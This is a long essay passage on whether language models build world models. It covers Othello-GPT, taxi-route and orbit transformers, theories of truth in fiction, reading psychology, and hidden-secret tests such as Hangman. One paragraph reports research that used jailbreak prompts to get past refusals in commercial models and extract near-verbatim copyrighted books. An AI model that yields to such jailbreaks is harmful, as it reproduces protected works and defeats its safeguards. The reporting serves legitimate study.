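This objection concerns the transition rule, δ, in the formal definition. Othello-GPT represents the states, and its predictions depend on them, but it applies many narrower rules where a person would apply one rule about trapped discs. A defender can reply that δ is any function that gives the correct next state, however long it takes to write down. This reply holds only if the narrower rules together give the correct result in every position, including those unlike the training positions, and nobody has established that they do.

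Other evidence suggests that the network sometimes predicts legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

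How well the model follows the rules also varies over a game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the random-game version gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. The most likely move is almost always legal, but sampling will sometimes pick an illegal one. The activations carry some trace of these errors. A score based on how much the activations change from one move to the next ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

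### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test. They imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it keeps no record of the board. Telling two boards apart requires sequences of moves long enough to fill a column.

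Their two metrics therefore compare longer continuations. *Compression* measures whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. In the key world, "take" and "take, return, take" are two such histories. If the network allows a rattle after the longer history but not the shorter one, the pair scores 0. It scores 1 only if the network allows the same continuations after both.

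*Distinction* measures whether a network separates two histories that lead to different states, such as "take" and "take, return". Silence and "return" can follow the shorter history but not the longer one, which makes two true differences. Recall is the share of true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true. A network that allows silence after both histories but "return" only after "take" reproduces one of the two true differences, so its recall is 0.5. If it also allows a second "take" after "take" but not after "take, return", one of its two differences is false, so its precision is also 0.5.

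Vafa and colleagues applied the metrics to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They generated one set of rides with the shortest routes, another with the shortest routes after randomly changing the distances to imitate traffic, and a third with random routes. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91% of examples.

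The scores in the table range from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of routes that stayed legal when the researchers swapped the network's chosen turn for a random legal one with a probability of 10% or 75% at each step. The swaps always left a possible route to the destination.

| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal routes, 10% detours | Legal routes, 75% detours |
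|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

All three networks look nearly perfect in the first column. With detours, the share of legal routes falls sharply for the two networks trained on efficient routes. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the shortest-path network's share from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks handles detours far better, but it failed to treat matching histories alike for half the states. Its share of legal routes also fell to 51% when the researchers chose the turn to which it assigned the lowest probability at 75% of the steps.

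The researchers also drew the street map implied by that network's routes. Some of its streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's, and drew a map from those. This second map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

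The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does well on the same two metrics, compression and distinction, and still plays nearly perfect games when the researchers force detours on it. The version trained on championship games does badly on both and fails as soon as detours begin. In both domains, networks learned more about the world from aimless data than from purposeful data, probably because expert players and efficient drivers leave most possible moves and routes untried.

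### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences giving the positions of planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted later positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The simulation followed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

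F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

with m₁ and m₂ the two masses and r the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of these forces and asked it for the forces in other systems. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its answers. For one sample of solar systems the best fit was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. The other four samples gave four other laws, none of them Newton's. A comparison network that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly gave the correct law every time.

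They ran a similar test on Othello. They trained networks further on small sets of examples that gave each board a random answer, then checked whether a network gave the same answer for two histories that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned from 20 million games did so at a rate of 0.703, and one that had learned from none did so at 0.708. The networks seemed instead to group boards that allow the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

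This result is compatible with the near-perfect probes because the two methods measure different things. A probe tests whether the activations encode the board, while further training on a new task tests what the network most readily uses to learn that task. A network could use a board to predict moves without using it to learn the new task.

The orbits also show that the answer depends on which world the researcher means. Kepler could predict planets' positions from ellipses long before Newton explained them with forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines why gravity failed to emerge in the transformer, reserves the term "world model" for something that captures mechanisms as Newton's laws do. But Kepler's ellipses satisfy the formal definition if the world contains only the planets' positions along known orbits, since each position determines the next. Similarly, a language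 model could have an accurate model of where Mara's key is and a poor one of why Oswin took it.

### A good map and a lost driver

The evidence so far shows that nearly perfect prediction isn't enough to establish a world model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that an incoherent map means the taxi network trained on random walks had no model at all. They found a distinct pattern of activations inside the network for each intersection, and could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy.

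The network also uses these patterns. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, the researchers subtracted the pattern for its current intersection and added the pattern for another one, from which a different turn leads to the destination. The network then produced the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used patterns for random intersections and 0% without an edit. For 89.2% of the legal moves tested, a probe could identify the next intersection from the activations, so the network also represents much of the transition rule.

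According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of which intersection it is at. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal at the right one. A driver with an excellent map could make the same mistake by misjudging his location.

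They also reinterpret the compression score. In 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same place, the activations gave the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They argue that these pairs fail because the continuations are difficult, not because the network represents the two histories as ending in different places. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, though much of the failure remained.

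The correction applies only to random walks. In the network trained on shortest paths, which found the shortest route 97% of the time, the researchers could identify only 12.7% of the intersections with the same accuracy. (The earlier figure of 91% was an average over examples, not a count of intersections.) The original conclusion about this network therefore looks right.

### Is a partial model still a model?

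Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply to the general worry by arguing that their equations need to hold only approximately, because few networks compute anything perfectly. They think many networks, including Othello-GPT, combine a world model with assorted heuristics. The world model then explains part of what such a network does. This reply is reasonable, because a model can be imperfect and still count as a model, as a street map does when it is missing an alley.

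The idea of a partial model needs a limit, because almost any successful predictor resembles the true world to some degree. One way to set the limit is to check whether the errors are consistent. A map that omits an alley is wrong about that alley whichever route the reader took to it, and is still right about the next street. If a network's answer about a street changes with the route that led there, the network either isn't using a single map or isn't finding its place on it. A claim that a network has a partial model should therefore specify which states the model covers and in which situations the claim holds, so that someone can test it there.

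*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that language models partly recover the world behind a planning problem after further training on carefully chosen examples. It contrasts this with an earlier study in which models without that training were poor at predicting whether an action was allowed and what it would do.

For stories, the most useful closed domain may be a seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave to eight language models in 2024. Three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements such as "A is in seat 1" one at a time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the full arrangement. But its compression score was 0.21, which means that when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each. Much stronger models have since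 replaced all eight, so these scores are weak evidence about newer models.

A state in this puzzle is the set of arrangements that the statements still allow. After "A is in seat 1", two arrangements remain, and a perfect model of the puzzle keeps both. A story's state can work the same way, so a language model could meet the formal definition for Mara's story even if it hasn't fixed what the key opens.

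## What is true in a fictional world

In Othello, the rules and the moves so far determine the board, so researchers could work out each position and compare it with what a probe found in the network. They can't check the story of Mara's tin this way, because Mara, Oswin and the tin never existed. There are only the story's few sentences and whatever readers may fairly add to them. Even so, it is correct to say that Oswin, not Mara, ends up with the key, and philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about why.

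Philosophers usually begin by treating "Oswin has the key" as short for "In the story, Oswin has the key", which can be true although Oswin doesn't exist. Being true in the story is different from being stated in the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that a narrator may be unreliable, and that much of what is true in a story never appears in it. Adding every fact about the real world to the text doesn't work either, because some of those facts contradict the story. For example, no famous detective called Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street in the real London. An account of truth in fiction therefore has to explain which real-world facts carry over into the story.

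### Lewis's two analyses

The best-known account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Truth in fiction* (1978) treats a storyteller as pretending to report things that really happened. Lewis considers all the possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, in which someone tells the same story and is reporting known facts. In some of these worlds Oswin is seven feet tall, and in others keys drift through the walls of tins. Lewis picks out the worlds that differ least from our own, and whatever holds in those is true in the story.

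Let T be the set of worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, and let d(w, v) stand for how much two worlds differ. On Analysis 1, a statement φ is true in the story if T contains some world w where φ holds, such that

d(w, @) < d(v, @) for every world v in T where φ fails,

where @ is the actual world. Nobody can calculate d, which stands for a judgement about how much two worlds differ on balance.

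In our world, a solid object stays where someone puts it and is never in two places at once. A world where Oswin pockets the key and the tin still holds it would need a miracle that nothing in the story requires, so it is further from ours than a world where the key has left the tin. So in the story, the key is no longer in the tin. It is less certain that the tin is empty, because a world where the tin holds a forgotten button is about as close to ours as a world where it doesn't.

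Analysis 1 can give implausible results when a story conflicts with facts that nobody had in mind. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope and killed the victim. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes a 1970 article by Carl Gans, who pointed out that this viper isn't a constrictor, can't make the necessary movements and so couldn't have climbed the rope. (The Stanford entry uses the same example but mistakenly calls the snake a constrictor.) Analysis 1 implies that Holmes bungled the case, which is surely the wrong result.

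Analysis 2 therefore measures distance from what the story's original community believed. It counts only *overt* beliefs, which more or less everyone holds, more or less everyone thinks that everyone holds, and so on. Let B be the set of worlds where all these beliefs are true. A statement φ is true in the story if, for every world b in B, T contains some world w where φ holds, such that

d(w, b) < d(v, b) for every world v in T where φ fails.

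Conan Doyle's readers had no shared belief that would stop the snake from climbing, so Holmes solved the case.

The two analyses agree about Mara's tin, since common beliefs about keys and tins are correct. They would disagree if the story came from a town where everyone believed that brass cures fever, and if Oswin had a fever at the start and woke up well with the brass key in his pocket. On Analysis 1 his recovery is a coincidence, while on Analysis 2 the key presumably cured him.

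Both analyses also make too much true. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, Analysis 1 makes that true in the Holmes stories and in Mara's story. Analysis 2 avoids this, but it makes God exist in every Victorian novel that doesn't mention religion, because Victorian England was overtly theistic. Kendall Walton, who proposed two similar principles without possible worlds, concluded that they are only rules of thumb and that no single principle governs how readers fill in a story. Stacie Friend instead holds that everything true in reality is also true in a fiction unless the work excludes it.

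Researchers can still test a language model despite this disagreement by choosing facts on which all the accounts agree, such as the key having left the tin. But the example of Napoleon's hair shows that no reader or model could store everything that is true in a story. It is more reasonable to ask whether a model can work out an implied fact when the story depends on it.

### What the story leaves open

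In some of the closest worlds where Mara's story is fact, the key opens a clock case. In others it opens a door or a diary, and these are just as close. So "the key opens a clock" isn't true in the story, and neither is "the key doesn't open a clock". But "the key either opens a clock or doesn't" is true in the story, because it holds in every possible world. If F(φ) means that φ is true in the story, then

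F(φ or not φ) holds, but neither F(φ) nor F(not φ) does.

In the Stanford entry's example, Holmes certainly has a liver, although no story mentions it. But nothing makes it true that his liver is of average size.

This incompleteness differs from ignorance. There is a fact about which locks a real key fits, even if nobody ever discovers it. There is no such fact yet about Mara's key. The next page may supply one that also applies to the earlier scenes, so that in the longer story the key was already a clock key when Mara put it in the tin.

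A *fictional world* is therefore not one of Lewis's possible worlds, which are complete. Lewis matched a story to a set of worlds, much as the state of the seating puzzle was a set of possible arrangements. Others have treated a fictional world as a set of truths. The world-running claim requires a language model to maintain a single world in which everything is settled. A model that did this would hold more than the story makes true.

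### Winged horses and burning water

Marie-Laure Ryan (1980), in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*, named the principle of minimal departure, which holds that readers fill the gaps in a story from reality. They keep the story's world as close as possible to the real one and change only what the text requires. *Possible Worlds*, an entry in a handbook of narrative theory, gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse with wings. The principle resembles Analysis 1, but it describes how people read. Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, uses it to explain why no fictional world can be invented from nothing.

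Suppose Mara begins her story by saying that water burns in her country. Oswin knocks over a lamp, the curtains catch fire, and a jug of water stands on the table. Under minimal departure, the curtains, the jug and Oswin's wish to save the house stay as they would be in the real world. But throwing the water would make the fire worse, and Oswin has lived there all his life, so he should know this and reach for a blanket. A writer who followed only the usual course of fires in stories would have him throw the water and put the fire out.

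It is harder to say how far the change should spread. Real water doesn't burn because it is already the product of burning hydrogen, so burning water would require different chemistry. People are mostly water, so perhaps Oswin himself could catch fire from a lamp. Walton calls such puzzles "silly questions". One of his examples is how Othello manages to speak superb verse, in English, while in such distress. Walton thinks readers should mostly ignore these questions, and a fair test of a language model would likewise include questions about the fire but not about Oswin's chemistry.

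Sometimes the relevant background comes from other stories rather than reality. In an otherwise typical zombie story, zombies stumble and don't run, even if no sentence says so, because that is how they move in other zombie stories. Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, gives a similar example, a dragon called Scrulch. Audiences combine what different storytellers have told them about dragons, so Scrulch breathes fire even if his own tale hardly mentions it. A model that always filled such gaps with facts about real animals would get this wrong.

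A reader also has to judge who is speaking. Lewis discusses an Australian song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. If we take the song as known fact, Dave is the best at everything. Lewis instead considers worlds where the teller is really doing what the singer pretends to do, which is telling boastful lies. Gregory Currie prefers an account without possible worlds, in which a statement is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's fictional author believes it. This fictional author is part of the make-believe and may not believe what an unreliable narrator says.

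Currie's account fits well with Andreas's suggestion that a language model infers an author and writes as that author would. If Currie is right, inferring the author's beliefs is most of what it takes to know what is true in the story. But critics think the hidden author is unnecessary, and Alex Byrne objects that some stories describe a world without intelligent life, which therefore has no one to tell the story.

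### When a story contradicts itself

Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both, so on the original analyses there is no world in which the stories are known fact, and every statement about Holmes comes out true. To avoid this, Lewis first proposed the method of *intersection*, which takes several minimally corrected versions of the stories and counts as true only what is true in all of them. By this method, it is true that Watson was wounded, but not that he was wounded in the shoulder or that he was wounded in the leg.

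By 1983 Lewis thought this gave up too much of what the stories explicitly say. He preferred the method of *union*, which counts a statement as true if it is true in at least one consistent fragment. Suppose Mara's tin is blue all over on the first page and green all over on the ninth, and nobody has painted it. Deleting either description leaves a consistent story. By union, it is true that the tin is blue and true that it is green, but not true that it is both. Union therefore gives up the ordinary rule that two truths can be joined with "and". Lewis accepted that, and allowed that both methods might be useful as two senses of truth in an inconsistent story.

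The fragments needn't be as long as possible. Lewis believed that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through, and suggested that the book without its final chapters might be the natural fragment.

Neither method works well for a story whose point is the contradiction. Graham Priest's *Sylvan's Box* describes a box that is both empty and not empty, and a reader who splits it into an empty-box story and a full-box story misses that point. Lewis suspected that the hardest cases are meant to defeat attempts to work out what is true in them. Other philosophers admit impossible worlds to handle them. Currie points out that people can believe impossible things, so a fictional author can too, but it is hard to see when a reader could reasonably infer that someone believes both halves of Priest's story.

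In a story about Mara, the ordinary slip matters most. Calling the tin green on page nine is a mistake, but it doesn't mean that the key is back or that Mara is holding it. A model can make this mistake and still get the rest of the situation right, as Conan Doyle did despite his own slips.

### What readers keep in mind

Until the early 1980s, most psychologists who studied reading thought that a reader built a memory of the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, credit two 1983 books with changing this view, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch introduced the term *situation model* for a reader's representation of the events a text describes. Readers build it alongside a representation of the wording.

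Linking each sentence to the one before isn't enough to produce such a model. Zwaan and Radvansky reproduce a passage whose sentences are linked this way but don't form a single situation. It starts with two Danish fishmongers fighting, moves on to the stronger one's cousin, who is in prison, then to the fishmonger's wife, who has lost her bathing cap, and ends with her double-parked car.

In *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995), Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed that readers index each event on five dimensions: time, space, cause, goals, and the people involved. They supported this with an experiment in which people grouped verbs from stories. The more of these indexes a new event shares with the situation so far, the easier it is to add. Oswin taking the key is easy to add because it involves the same man and, as far as the reader knows, the same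 place and time. A sentence about a stranger in Lisbon ten years later would be harder to add.

A small 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows the difference between wording and situation. People heard that three turtles were resting on a log and a fish swam beneath *them*. Later they often mistook a version with "beneath *it*" for the original. They rarely made this mistake when the original sentence put the turtles *beside* the log. The wording changes in the same way in both cases, but the situation stays the same only when the turtles are on the log, because a fish under them is then also under the log.

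In an experiment by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), also reported by Zwaan and Radvansky, people read about John, who either put on or took off his sweatshirt before jogging. Two sentences later, they were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if he had taken it off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In other experiments, people memorised a map of a building and then read about someone walking through it. They responded fastest to questions about objects in the character's current room. They were slower for the room the character had just left and for rooms on the route that the text hadn't mentioned, but still faster than for rooms further away, which suggests that they had followed the walk through the unmentioned rooms.

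The map experiments show what readers can do, but they may exaggerate what readers usually do. Participants had memorized the building and knew they would be asked about it. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that people keep track of space without such prompting. Other inferences also depend on the task. Some people read that a man was unhappy with his dental health and phoned the dentist, while others read that he was unhappy with his dental bill. The first group was then quicker to confirm that dentists require appointments. Singer and Halldorson found that this difference disappeared when they asked people to proofread the sentences. Zwaan and Radvansky still regard situation models as part of all language comprehension, but they count proofreading as a different activity.

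Human readers often have a sketchy model of a story, with more detail about what matters to the plot or to the task. It would be odd to require more than this from a language model before saying that it represents the story.

### Tests for a model of a story

A language model that represents Mara's story should get its implied facts right. Suppose the story continues with Oswin walking straight down to the harbour. The key is now at the harbour because it was in his pocket, although no sentence says so. The tin may or may not be there, since the story hasn't said whether he took it. In a second version, Oswin puts the key back in the tin and leaves the tin on the table before he goes. The words are nearly the same, but the key is still at home. If Oswin needs the key at the harbour, he should be able to take it out in the first version and have to go back for it in the second.

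The story about burning water tests whether the model follows a rule that contradicts reality. The test needs a comparison story without the opening sentence about water, in which throwing the water from the jug over the curtains should help. A model that avoids the water in both stories may only be responding to signs that something is wrong with the jug. In the burning-water story, the model should also change only what the rule affects, so a wet blanket is dangerous but a dropped jug still breaks.

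A question the story hasn't settled, such as what the key opens, needs a different kind of test because it has no correct answer yet. If someone asks, a good reply is that the story hasn't established this. If the model continues the story ten times, the key can open a clock in some versions and a door in others without error, as long as each version stays consistent. A probe might find that the model already represents the clock as the likelier choice before any sentence mentions one. That would be evidence about how the model is likely to continue the story, but the question would still be open in the story itself. If the probe found nothing, the model could still have represented everything that was true in the story so far.

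## Where a story could be stored, and whether unsaid facts are fixed

The answer to what Mara's key opens can be fixed before it appears in the text only if something already records or determines it. There are five places to look for this while a language model writes the story.

| Place | What the model adds there while writing | How long it lasts | What is left if someone deletes the visible text |
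|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | Until developers train the model again | Everything from training, and nothing about Mara |
| Visible context | Every word of the story | Until someone deletes it or it no longer fits | Nothing |
| Cached activations | Keys and values for every token, at every layer | Until the software clears them | The whole cache, if the software keeps it |
| Hidden reasoning text | Plans and drafts that come before a reply | Often a single turn | The drafts, if the software keeps them |
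| External notes | Whatever the model or the program around it saves | Until someone erases them | All the notes |

Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they reply, in text that the user sees only in summary or not at all. This text is part of the model's context while it composes the reply. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 developer documentation showing that standard chat interfaces discard this text after the reply. In November 2025 they asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman, in which one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. The summary of its reasoning named GALAXY as the word, and the reply showed six blanks. When they asked whether there was an "A", the new reasoning named JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there wasn't.

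External notes are text that a program keeps outside the conversation and pastes back into the context when needed. Someone using a model to write a novel might keep a list of characters and objects this way, and note in it that Mara's key opens a clock case. Deleting the chapters wouldn't affect the list. But the model can't use the note until the program puts it into the context, so external notes affect the story only as text, just as hidden reasoning does.

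### Novels in the weights

The weights stay fixed while a model writes, so it has no trace of Mara in a new conversation unless some program has saved notes. Training on a story does change the weights, and it can change how a model behaves as well as what it can recite.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measured how much of a book a model's weights can hold. The researchers gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the rest, in some cases with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. If the model complied, they kept asking it to continue, then measured how much of the book it had reproduced nearly word for word. In the best run, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book. It reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. But in most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright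 books, the share was 10% or less.

A model can score low on a book even if the book is stored in its weights, because it may refuse to continue or lose track of its place in the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) instead calculates the probability that models whose weights anyone can download will produce passages from particular books, such as *The Handmaid's Tale*.

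If a model has memorised a detective novel, its weights fix the murderer's name even while the text so far leaves it open. But reciting the novel shows only that the model has stored the novel's wording. The model might still be unable to work out who was in the library at midnight.

None of this applies to Mara's story, which wasn't in any model's training data. The weights do contain tendencies learned from many other stories about keys, and these may make a clock case a likelier answer than a submarine. But they don't settle the answer, which could also be a door.

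### The cache

For each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and most software saves these in a cache to avoid recomputing them. By the time Oswin shakes the tin, the cache covers every token of the story so far, and any record that the tin is empty is probably in it.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) examines whether the cache contains anything of its own. The residual stream is the usual name for the list of activations, h, that each layer reads and adds to. A layer gets a token's key and value by putting h on a standard scale and multiplying it by fixed weights:

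k = R W_K norm(h) and v = W_V norm(h),

where R is a rotation that depends only on the token's position. The researchers rebuilt the keys and values from h in six models from four families, including LLaMA and Qwen3, and found no error at all. The software could discard the cache without changing a single output token.

The first h for any token comes from a fixed table with one entry per vocabulary item. The weights determine every later step, so the model can rebuild the whole cache from the story's tokens, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The model could also continue as before if someone erased the story and kept the cache, because attention uses the stored keys and values rather than the text.

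The information in the cache is derived from another store, but that shouldn't count against the claim that models track a story. The total on a restaurant bill adds no information to the prices above it, but someone had to work it out, and whoever pays can rely on it without adding up the prices again. A record that the tin is empty could be useful to the model in the same way.

The cache can hold something that isn't in the text if a researcher puts it there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, and while it processed that message they added a pattern associated with the word "lightning". When the model had to name the thought in its reply, it named lightning. Rebuilding the cache from the message would have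 removed the pattern, because no word in the message produced it.

In an ordinary run, nobody edits the activations, and the only randomness comes from sampling tokens, each of which becomes part of the text. If a model picked a secret word at random, it could store the result only in hidden reasoning or notes. It could still arrive at a word without sampling if the text and the weights together determined one.

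### Twenty questions

A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object, such as a teaspoon, and checks each question against it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot without hidden reasoning doesn't do this. Each of its answers only has to fit the ones before it, and all the objects that still fit remain in what they call *superposition*, a spread of probability over the possibilities. If the chatbot has said that the object is smaller than a cat and made of metal, the object could still be a teaspoon or a thimble. Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the problem is easy to fix, because the chatbot could name an object in a hidden monologue or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

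In the regeneration test, a chatbot that switches from a teaspoon to a thimble can't have been answering about one particular object all along. Getting the same object every time would prove much less. When a model's *temperature* setting is zero, the software running it always picks the likeliest token, so the chatbot would reveal a teaspoon on every attempt even if nothing had favoured a teaspoon until the last question. Ruling this out requires asking for the object at several points in the same game.

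Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things, told it to choose one secretly, and had a second model ask it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and then continued the original conversation without that question. Most of the choosing models ran at temperature zero.

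For every model with a reported figure, the chosen item changed at least once in 94% or more of the games. GPT-4o's choice changed in every game, on 43% of turns when the item was a number and 23% when it was a named thing. Yet a model acting as judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's visible answers. Since a temperature of zero removes nearly all the randomness, the changes in the item must have come mostly from the conversation getting longer. The item depended on everything in the conversation so far, including questions that should have had no bearing on it.

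Luo and colleagues further trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those it gave at the start. This reduced the share of turns on which the number changed from 37% to 14%, but the number still changed at some point in 95% of games.

### Ten numbers that should add up to one

A different test needs only one question per conversation. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 fresh conversations for each number. An honest player who has a number in mind says yes to that number and no to the other nine. However often she favours one number over another, her chances of saying yes must therefore satisfy

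P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For seven of the models the total was exactly zero, so they answered "no" to every number every time. This is probably because any single guess is usually wrong, which makes "no" the likelier answer to each question on its own.

A few models had totals close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, whose total was 1.085. That looks like a coincidence, because the same model's total was 2.18 when Huang and colleagues used numbers up to 3 and 0.08 when they used numbers up to 20.

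At a temperature of 0.1, this version of GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number. Someone who always picks 7 would answer in much the same way. Huang and colleagues treat this as a bias towards a popular number. It probably is, but a strong enough bias also settles which number the player has.

They also played a longer game, with 60 objects and questions such as whether the secret object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself within 250 questions in 86.5% of games, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a fixed object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every question and gave it the correct order of sizes, weights and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions would apparently have happened even with a fixed object.

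### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues try to prove that an ordinary chatbot can't keep a secret of its own choosing. They start with a *public-only chat agent*, whose reply depends on nothing except the visible conversation. If Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before turn t and xₜ is the user's new message, the agent's reply yₜ is a draw from

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The agent then plays a game in which it must choose a secret s and answer every message by a fixed rule, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, s is the word and R gives the places where a guessed letter occurs.

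The paper defines two properties that a good host should have. *Hidden-state consistency* means that for some fixed secret s, every reply is the one R gives for s. *Public underdetermination* means that the conversation remains compatible with at least one other secret until the rules of the game have narrowed the options to one. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

The proof starts from a moment when at least two words are still possible. Suppose the user can see six blanks and has guessed nothing, so GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit. The user asks for an "A". If the secret is GALAXY, the host must fill in the second and fourth blanks, and if it is JUNGLE, the host must say no. But the visible conversation is identical in both cases, so the agent's probabilities for its reply are identical too. One set of probabilities can't make both replies certain.

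This argument has a gap. A host could use the word "planet" in every game. Its replies would depend only on the visible conversation, so it would be a public-only agent. It would answer every guess correctly for "planet", so it would be consistent. After the first few guesses, other words would still fit the blanks, so the secret couldn't be deduced from the conversation. This host would have both of the properties that are incompatible according to the theorem.

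The proof fails for this host because it assumes that the same conversation could have taken place with a different secret. With the "planet" host it couldn't. The same goes for any host whose secret is a fixed function f of the opening message and its own first reply, since the rule

yₜ = R(f(x₁, y₁), Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

uses only public text. The secret could even vary from game to game. A host might open with "I have a word in mind" in one game and "Ready when you are" in another, and have a different word for each greeting.

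What the proof does establish is narrower. Suppose the host draws its secret S at random, and after some conversation H two words remain possible given every detail of that conversation, down to the choice of greeting:

P(S = s | H) > 0 and P(S = s′ | H) > 0.

Then no public-only agent is guaranteed to answer correctly, whichever word was drawn. So the theorem rules out a random secret that leaves no trace in the text, but not a secret that the opening text determines.

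Baldelli and colleagues come close to this point in an appendix, where they remark that with a fixed prompt and a temperature of zero, a model would always arrive at the same secret. They could still object that a host who always picks "planet" hasn't chosen anything, and that a secret isn't private if anyone with a copy of the model can work it out. That objection is fair for a game, but fiction doesn't need privacy or chance. If a model always arrived at the clock case from the opening of Mara's story, the fact would be settled from the start, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

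### What the models did

The Hangman paper tests whether models settle such facts. Baldelli and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, model families with downloadable weights, on Hangman and a medical exercise. In the exercise, the model answers a trainee's yes-or-no questions about the symptoms of an undisclosed illness. The player was a simple program, and the temperature was 0.3.

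After four turns they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy the player asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others the player asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all were supposed to fit the answers so far. A model passed if it answered yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four, and hadn't already given the secret away. The table shows the percentage of passes in 50 games per condition.

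| Model | Hangman, visible chat only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Hangman, private notes | Illness, visible chat only | Illness, reasoning kept | Illness, private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

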